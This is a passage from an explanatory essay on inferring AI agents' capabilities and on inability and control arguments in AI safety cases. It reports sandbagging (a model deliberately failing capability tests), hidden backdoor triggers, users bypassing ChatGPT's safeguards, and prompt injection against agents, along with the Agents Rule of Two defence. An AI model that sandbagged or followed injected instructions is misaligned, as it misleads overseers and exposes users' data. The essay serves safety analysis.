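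### If the agent changes

An update to the agent may make a learned model incorrect. *Differential Assessment of Black-Box AI Agents* (Nayyar, Verma and Srivastava, 2022) gives the example of a rover that could collect a rock sample with a half-full battery. After an update it needs a full battery, so mission planners who rely on the old model may collect too few samples.

The program updates the old model instead of starting again. In experiments, the work this took was proportional to how much the agent had changed. New abilities are easier to notice than lost ones, because an agent that does something the old model rules out must have gained an ability, while an agent that has lost one may avoid the situations where it would have used it.

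The program can find lost abilities by having the agent carry out a plan that used to work. If the agent always chooses the shortest route, the program can also compare that route with the shortest one in the old model. For example, if the agent now takes six steps to reach a goal that takes four in the old model, at least one of those four steps must have stopped working. This inference fails if the agent takes unnecessary detours, like the grid agent that opened a door it didn't need to open.

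Nayyar and colleagues also assume that the same vocabulary still works after the update, and that the tester knows the names of any new actions. The second assumption would fail if an update gave an agent internet access without anyone noticing.

### If the agent doesn't cooperate

An agent has few opportunities to mislead the tester if it only carries out a fixed plan in a simulator, since the simulator determines the results. It has many more if it decides how to pursue a goal, as in the video games and PCML. If the agent is sandbagging, the program will learn an accurate model of its sandbagged behavior rather than of what it can do.

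Adding "this is a test" to the vocabulary would not solve this by itself, because the condition is true in every query. The program could in principle learn that the agent succeeds only if the condition is false, but it has no observations of what happens in that case. It could compare the two cases only if some queries were indistinguishable from real use.

### Learning without queries

Some agents, such as people, can't be put in a simulator. *Learning of Agent Capability Models with Applications in Multi-agent Planning* (Zhang and Kambhampati, 2014) describes a method that needs only the state before and after each attempt. The resulting *capability model* estimates the probability that the agent has some plan leading from one partial description of the world to another, but doesn't specify the plan.

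In their example, a manager has hired a courier and may know only which parcels arrived, not how the courier moved them. The courier may or may not have a trolley, or the money to rent one. An expert draws a diagram of which conditions affect which others, and the program then estimates the probabilities from past deliveries.

For example, suppose the program initially treats success and failure as equally likely. A common way to represent this is to start with a count of one success and one failure, both with and without a trolley. If the courier then delivers 8 of 10 parcels with a trolley and 3 of 10 without one, the estimated chances of delivery are 9/12 = 75% and 4/12 ≈ 33%. The manager can use these estimates to plan, perhaps by having a robot put a trolley in the van every morning.

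This is useful even though the manager knows nothing about the courier's individual actions. But the expert may leave out something important, such as whether the courier can drive a manual car. The estimates also don't quite match the definition, because a courier who forgets to use their trolley lowers the estimate even though a plan for delivering the parcel existed. The model measures how often the courier succeeds, which is usually what the manager wants to know.

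### Finding a model in the agent's choices

In 2025 Jonathan Richens, David Abel, Alexis Bellot and Tom Everitt proved that if an agent is good at a wide enough range of goals, one can work out an accurate model of its environment from its choices alone.

Imagine a robot in a corridor with a slippery floor. Each time it tries to step left, it has a 10% chance of slipping. We give it a goal that it can satisfy in either of two ways:

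- step left 100 times and slip at most *k* times, or
- step left 100 times and slip more than *k* times.

The robot's first action commits it to one of these. A competent robot picks the more likely one, so it chooses "more than *k*" when *k* is small and "at most *k*" when *k* is large. It switches when *k* is around 10, so we can infer that it slips about 10% of the time. We can recover the whole model by repeating this for every action and state.

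The theorem covers goals with up to n parts. It requires that for every such goal, the agent's probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. If the true probability of a transition is p, the error in the recovered value is then at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For a perfect agent (δ = 0), goals with 101 parts and p = 0.1, the error is at most 0.042. If the agent is only guaranteed to do half as well as possible, the bound rises to 0.06. The theorem also assumes that there are finitely many states, that the agent can see which one it is in, that the environment's rules don't change, and that every state can be reached from every other, which rules out a corridor with a hole that the robot can't climb out of.

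The range of goals is essential. Richens and colleagues also show that an agent pursuing only immediate results doesn't need to contain such a model. "Contain" here means only that an observer can calculate the model from the agent's choices. The agent might not store the model in any recognizable form or consult it when acting.

The theorem is also hard to use to find out what an agent can do, because it assumes that the agent is good at every goal in a very large set. If the agent always fails at even one achievable goal, δ is 1 and the bound gives no information. This assumption may be stricter than necessary, since in a small simulated experiment the researchers recovered fairly accurate models from agents that failed completely at some goals. But the recovered model, like Amarel's, describes only the environment, not how competent the agent is.

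## Can a deduction replace an evaluation in a safety argument?

Before releasing an AI system, a developer may have to convince a regulator, or its own managers, that the system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. A *safety case* is a structured argument for such a claim, with evidence for each step. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues note that six UK industries use them and describe how AI developers could write their own.

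An inability argument is the claim that a system is safe because it can't do the harmful thing. For this argument to hold, Clymer and colleagues require that the system be unable to cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even if the developer published it and removed every restriction.

### The premises of an inability argument

The standard argument has six premises. It relies on a *red team*, a group that looks for ways the system or its users could cause harm, and on *proxy tasks*, which are safe stand-ins for dangerous ones.

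| Premise | What supports it |
|---|---|
| **1. The red team has listed strategies for causing a catastrophe** | a search by experts |
| **2. A system that can't do the proxy tasks can't carry out these strategies** | deduction, if each task is a necessary step; otherwise a correlation |
| **3. The system can't do the proxy tasks, even after fine-tuning** | tests |
| **4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out the ability to do these tasks** | tests on other models, and assumptions |
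| **5. The system will stay unable while it is in use, even if it learns or someone modifies it** | forecasts and monitoring |
| **6. The red team is good enough at finding strategies, compared with users and the system** | judgment |

The conclusion follows from the premises by a short deduction:

- If the system can cause a catastrophe, it can do so by a strategy on the red team's list (premises 1 and 6).
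- If it can carry out a strategy on the list, it can do the proxy task for that strategy (premise 2).
- It can't do any of the proxy tasks (premises 3, 4 and 5).
- So it can't cause a catastrophe.

The claim about the red team's list is a closed-world assumption. Clymer and colleagues accept that every red team will miss some strategies, so they require only that the red team compete well enough with the people and systems that might look for those strategies. This weakens the conclusion from "the agent can't" to "the agent probably can't". In *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, a paper on AI systems that might secretly pursue their own goals, Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) say there is no agreed procedure for making sure that a list of threats is complete.

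The claim about proxy tasks is a matter of logic only if no strategy can succeed without them. In one of Clymer and colleagues' examples, the strategy is for an AI to support itself on the internet and build up money, and the proxy task is to open an account on Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small jobs. An AI that can't open the account may still earn money another way, so its failure is evidence that it can't carry out the strategy, but not proof.

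The claim that the system can't do the tasks depends on all the conditions that must hold for fine-tuning to show that an ability is absent. Balesni and colleagues give an example of how fine-tuning can understate an ability. Suppose a model is best at physics problems when it writes a simulation, but the testers fine-tune it on algebraic solutions. The model may switch to algebra and do worse than before.

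They also point out that a developer can't rule out sandbagging just by showing that the model fails tests of the strategic reasoning that sandbagging requires. A model capable of that reasoning could fail the tests on purpose, so the developer needs other evidence that it didn't.

Clymer and colleagues' main remedy for all these gaps is a *margin of safety*. Testers also give the system easier versions of each dangerous task, to measure how far it is from being able to do the real one. If it fails even the easy versions, a missed strategy or a better prompt is less likely to be enough for it to do the dangerous task. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has a very large margin. The margin shrinks as systems improve, and Clymer and colleagues rate inability arguments as weak for very capable systems. A system that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous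 abilities too.

### One branch of a cybersecurity argument

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works out an inability argument for cyberattacks in much more detail. It divides each claim into more specific ones until a test or a document can support them. Each division includes an extra claim that the specific claims together cover the original one.

The table follows one branch from top to bottom. A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software that an attacker could use. In the template's exercises, the solver has to find a piece of text hidden in a computer system.

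| Claim | What connects it to the next claim |
|---|---|
| **The model poses no unacceptable cyber risk** | every attack is either conventional or novel |
| **Conventional attacks with its help pose no unacceptable risk** | the developer has identified the relevant threats, or at least the easiest ones |
| **It can't raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice at attacking critical infrastructure** | the chosen exercises and pass marks are good proxies |
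| **It can't reach the apprentice's score on exercises in finding vulnerabilities** | the way of running the test suits the threat |
| **In the test, it scored below that level** | only lack of effort by the testers or sandbagging could have hidden a better score |
| **The testers made enough effort** | records of the test, independent review and the results of fine-tuning |

The first connection is the only one that Goemans and colleagues call logically true. Every attack is either conventional or not, so the two categories cover every attack. But the category of novel attacks includes everything unknown, and testers can't write exercises for attacks that nobody has imagined. For this category, the template relies on watching for new attacks after release and on a plan to take the model offline. Goemans and colleagues warn that harm could happen faster than the developer can respond, and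 that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. A developer that has published the model's weights can't withdraw the model at all.

They assume the last claim of completeness, about effort and sandbagging, without evidence. One could make this claim logically true too, by saying that the model's failure was either deliberate or not. But the testers would then have to rule out every accidental cause, including prompts and tools they never thought of.

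The step that focuses on the easiest threats also looks doubtful. Goemans and colleagues reason that a model that can't help with the least sophisticated attacks is unlikely to be a serious concern elsewhere. This would be sensible for a person, but the tasks that are easy for people aren't always easy for language models. The grid agent that PCML tested could fetch a key from across the grid but failed when it started near the key.

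A longer argument is also more likely to contain a false claim. If an argument needs ten independent claims and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%. If one is false, the model may still be harmless, but we can't conclude that from the argument. Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as simply true or false, and suggest that later versions assign probabilities.

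### Deriving an inability from the design

A developer could avoid many of these problems by proving that the system can't do something. Balesni and colleagues give what they call a trivial example: one can conclude from GPT-2's design and training data that it can't process audio.

Part of the proof that GPT-2 can't understand a recording comes from its design. It takes only text as input, so someone would have to write the recording out as a list of numbers. GPT-2 reads at most 1,024 tokens at a time, and telephone-quality sound has 8,000 measurements per second, so even at one token per measurement the model would receive about an eighth of a second. The rest of the proof comes from the training data. GPT-2 learned from web pages, which gave it little reason to learn what such numbers mean. This argument doesn't depend on how GPT-2 behaves in a test, so no tester has to search for a better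 prompt, and GPT-2 can't fake the result.

However, if someone connects GPT-2 to a program that turns speech into text, the combined system can respond to recordings. The proof about GPT-2 is still correct, but it doesn't cover the combination. This matters little for GPT-2, because a person has to make the connection. Balesni and colleagues warn that a highly autonomous system could gain such an *affordance* (a resource or opportunity for action in its environment) without anyone intending to provide it. That would make it hard to rule out an action on the grounds that the system lacks the means.

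### Three sets of capabilities

Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, make this warning more precise by distinguishing three sets of capabilities:

- **Contextual capabilities** are what a system could do right now, with the affordances it has.
- **Reachable capabilities** also include what it could do with affordances that it could obtain from its present situation.
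- **Absolute capabilities** are what it could do with any affordances at all, whether or not it could ever obtain them.

Addition can be a reachable capability for a model such as GPT-4. The model may not be able to add two six-digit numbers by itself (newer models usually can), but if it can browse the web, it can open a calculator and get the answer there.

| Can the model add six-digit numbers? | Without a browser | With a browser |
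|---|---|---|
| **Contextual** | no | no |
| **Reachable** | no | yes |
| **Absolute** | yes | yes |

A stored trained model that nobody has loaded onto a computer is the opposite extreme. It has the absolute capability to chat, but it can't load itself, so chatting is neither a contextual nor a reachable capability.

If C(A) is the set of things a system could do with affordances A, its reachable capabilities are

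C(A) ∪ C(A′) ∪ C(A″) ∪ …,

where A′, A″ and so on are all the sets of affordances that it could obtain, starting from A. A list of present actions can establish at most an upper limit on C(A), since competence is a separate matter. Safety depends on the whole union, since it makes little difference to a victim whether the system had the means at the start or found them an hour later.

In principle, an action model can include the missing steps. In the STRIPS format, "open the calculator" would add the condition "has a calculator", which is a precondition for adding large numbers. Listing all such actions is difficult. "Browse the web" can give the system access to every program, service and person it could contact online, and anyone who derives an inability from a tool list that includes a browser has to describe all of these.

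The deduction becomes manageable if nothing the system can do adds to its affordances. The reachable set is then the same as the contextual one, so the original list is enough. Certificates that a planning problem is unsolvable rely on a similar condition, that no action leads out of a set of states. A program that can only move pieces on a simulated chessboard may be unable to add to its affordances, but an assistant that can install software is able to.

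This distinction also shows which safety argument a tool list can support. Clymer and colleagues' inability argument is about a system without restrictions, so a limit on its tools is irrelevant. "It has no internet access" belongs in what they call a *control argument*, which applies when a system might be dangerous without restrictions but can't cause a catastrophe given the measures around it. Clymer and colleagues also require that nobody can steal the model, because a thief could run it without the restrictions.

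### Why tests may not be enough

The best reason to want a proof is that it covers situations nobody tested. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that tests alone can't give enough confidence in systems that could cause great harm. OpenAI and its partners tested ChatGPT for several months, yet users got past its safety measures within a day of its release. In an extreme case, somebody could plant a hidden behavior that testers can't practically detect unless they know what triggers it.

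Tests can still put an upper bound on a failure rate. Dalrymple and colleagues say that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver having to intervene, its failure rate is probably less than one per million miles. This is optimistic, because a car with a rate of exactly one per million miles would have a 37% chance of completing the test without a failure. The 95% upper bound is about three failures per million miles. Dalrymple and colleagues add that such a bound is valid only while conditions stay the same, and other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to self-driving cars.

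One argument for relying on deduction is a comparison between AI and bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. After engineers developed a deeper theory, the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade. Better materials and inspections probably helped too, and engineers learn the strength of steel by testing it. So the comparison supports adding theory to tests more than replacing tests with theory.

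Dalrymple and colleagues also describe a method that combines deduction with testing. In a *fault tree*, an engineer measures how often each part fails and then calculates how often the whole system will. For example, if a car has two obstacle detectors that each miss one obstacle in a thousand, they will both miss the same obstacle only one time in a million. The two failure rates come from tests, and the combined rate is deduced from them by assuming that the detectors fail independently, which may be false in fog.

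### Guaranteed safe AI

For more dangerous systems, Dalrymple and colleagues propose *guaranteed safe AI*, a family of approaches with three components:

| Component | What it does | For a self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| **World model** | describes what may happen as a result of the system's outputs | roads, weather, other cars and the ways people may behave |
| **Safety specification** | states which results are acceptable | a ranked set of rules, including not hurting anyone |
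| **Verifier** | shows how reliably the system meets the specification in the world model | a proof, or an upper limit on the probability of breaking a rule |

The world model is an action model with probabilities. It should include every effect that matters for safety. If possible, it should also include more than could really happen, as a conservative model of a river does. People are too complicated to predict, so the model can contain a set of ways they might behave, and the verifier has to show that the system is safe for each of them. This is the same standard as in ATL, where a strategy has to work whatever the other agents do.

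If a neural network proposes a plan and the verifier proves the plan safe, no one needs to understand how the network came up with it. The proof may be too long for anyone to read, but Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a few hundred lines of code are enough to check it, and people can read those. They expect AI systems to do much of the laborious work of writing proofs.

Dalrymple and colleagues use "guaranteed" to cover several kinds of evidence. They rank verifiers from level 0, with no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, with a proof short enough for people to check. They consider level 8 sufficient for a strong guarantee, and a verifier at that level may still work by testing, as long as it can calculate how much of the space of possibilities it has covered. Their formal definition also allows estimates that would become correct with unlimited computation but can be wrong when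 the computation is stopped after a finite time.

Writing the specification may be as hard as modelling the world. Proving that a chatbot never gives harmful advice requires defining harm, and whether advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the person who follows it. A simpler specification may match people's judgment in ordinary cases but differ from it when a capable system looks for ways to satisfy the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest starting with narrower goals, such as proving that nobody can log into a computer without the right credentials, or that a DNA synthesizer can't make certain pathogens. These are inability claims about machines whose limits people can describe exactly.

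### Is the world too complicated to model?

Dalrymple and colleagues discuss the objection that nobody could build an accurate enough world model. One of their replies is that the model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. If a system provably stays safe in the model for n steps, the probability that it stays safe in the world is at least

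(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is one in a thousand, the guarantee for a thousand steps is only 37%, and raising it to 99% requires an ε of about one in 100,000. The proof can't supply ε, because ε describes how well the model matches the world. Someone has to estimate it from observations, which brings back the problem of situations that nobody has observed.

Another reply is that an AI system would need to carry out complicated plans reliably to be a serious danger, so the world must be predictable enough to model accurately. This doesn't seem to follow, because a proof of safety has to cover every route to harm, and a harmful plan needs an accurate description of only one of them.

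Their third, stronger reply is that every strategy for making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so other people can examine them. A proof is also much more useful if the system can check the proof's assumptions while running. For instance, a self-driving car whose safety proof assumes dry roads can check for rain during each trip and switch to a simpler backup system if it detects any.

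The laws of physics alone aren't always enough to derive a world model. As Dalrymple and colleagues note, whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that have to come from data.

### The Safeguarded AI program

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds Safeguarded AI, a program Dalrymple launched to develop this kind of assurance. Its original purpose was to support a general workflow for combining advanced AI with mathematical guarantees. Ammann writes in the program's revised plan, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, that the first version, from 2024, was meant to show that advanced AI could bring economic benefits in safety-critical fields.

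In November 2025, ARIA shifted the program's focus to expanding its tools. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that general AI systems had improved so fast that it made less sense to invest in specialized ones that could use those tools. ARIA cancelled the part of the program that was to develop the general workflow. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the program now concentrates on a broader mathematical toolkit and on applying it to cybersecurity.

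ARIA says its confidence in the overall vision hasn't changed, and nothing in its explanation suggests the approach failed a test. But the cancelled part would have been a good test of whether all three components can work together in a complicated setting. Cybersecurity is probably an easier place to start, because software has exact rules and programmers have long experience of proving things about it. Even there, a proof can be sound while the code around it has bugs, as happened with IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar.

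### Assuming that the agent is fully competent

A more modest use of deduction doesn't need a model of the whole world or of the agent. Deduction shows what the best possible user of the actions could do, which is an advantage for safety. A designer can assume that the agent will find and carry out any plan its tools allow, and then choose the tools so that no such plan leads to serious harm.

Control arguments use the same assumption. Clymer and colleagues suppose that some users and AI systems pursue their best available strategy for causing a catastrophe, and then ask whether the control measures would stop them. Measures that would stop the best strategy would also stop worse ones.

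In 2025 Meta proposed a simple rule of this kind, the Agents Rule of Two. It addresses *prompt injection*, in which somebody hides instructions in a web page or an email, and an AI agent that reads them follows them. Under the rule, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of these three properties in a session:

- It processes material from untrustworthy sources.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
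- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

Suppose an office assistant reads emails from strangers, can open customer records and can send emails. In the worst case, a stranger controls it completely and receives the records. If it reads only emails from trusted colleagues, no stranger can give it instructions. If it can't open the records, it has nothing private to send. If it can't send anything or make any changes, it can't leak the records. An agent that needs all three abilities should be supervised, for example by a person who approves its actions.

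The deduction assumes that the language model always follows hidden instructions, so the designer doesn't have to measure how often a particular model does. The deduction also remains valid when the supplier replaces the model, as long as the tools stay the same. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that many organizations use models that another company can update without notice.

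This approach has drawbacks. An assistant with only two of the properties can still cause trouble. For instance, if it reads strangers' emails and sends replies, a stranger might get it to send insulting messages in the company's name. Many useful assistants also need all three properties. To let such an agent work alone, the designer would need an evaluation to show that it can't carry out the harmful plan or won't follow it. The tool list also has to be correct, and the one for Anthropic's cybersecurity tests in 2026 was not.

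### What developers have to show

Current rules on the abilities of AI models rely heavily on tests. The EU's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For the most capable models, it calls for evaluations with state-of-the-art elicitation. Testers should at least match the efforts of people who might misuse the model, and give it tools like those it will have in practice. They should also reduce the risk that the model deceives them, for example by sandbagging.

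Goemans and colleagues similarly match the elicitation effort to the threat. A test about unskilled attackers may need little elicitation, but one about governments should use the best available prompts, tools and fine-tuning. They suggest testers stop once they no longer see avoidable failures and further work brings little improvement. This rule is practical, though it can't show that no better method exists. A government may also have better training data than the testers, so Goemans and colleagues recommend setting pass marks cautiously.

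Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies related to safety cases, and found that most safety cases for AI make a conditional claim and support it with observations. Only about a tenth or fewer of the studies connected their claims to monitoring after release. Lee and colleagues then sorted the kinds of claims, arguments and evidence in this literature. Their categories include several claims that a designer could partly derive from how a system is set up:

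| Type of claim | Example |
|---|---|
| **Access-limited** | it can't connect to outside databases or the internet |
| **Tool-limited** | it can run only approved tools in an isolated environment |
| **Actuation-limited** | it can't directly operate industrial equipment |
| **Modality-limited** | it processes only text |
| **Knowledge-limited** | it can't work out information from outside its approved sources |

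The first four concern the system's connections, so an engineer can inspect and enforce them. The last depends on what the model has learned and can infer, and is much harder to establish without tests.

According to Lee and colleagues, deduction suits containment and fixed rules, but it needs stable premises and is rarely enough for behavior that emerges from training or involves chance. They give the example of a system that can't leak sensitive data because it has no network access. This follows only if the network is the only way data can leave the system. If an employee reads the system's answers, the model of the system's actions has to include what the employee might do with them.

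They recommend that a safety case state which kind of reasoning supports each claim. In one of their examples, an organization wants to use an AI system to evaluate documents. The argument is that the system is acceptable because it meets the requirements in four areas:

- **Policy:** the organization has classified the risk and approved the system.
- **Testing:** the system passed its fairness and robustness tests with more than 95% success.
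- **Control:** only approved users can change the model's settings.
- **Monitoring:** the organization detects and records problems within 24 hours.

Lee and colleagues classify this as deductive reasoning, and the conclusion follows if meeting all four requirements is enough. An engineer can verify the access control by inspecting the system. But the testing requirement concerns a measured ability, and a success rate just above 95% allows almost one failure in twenty. This uncertainty carries over to the conclusion, however carefully the organization has checked the other three requirements.
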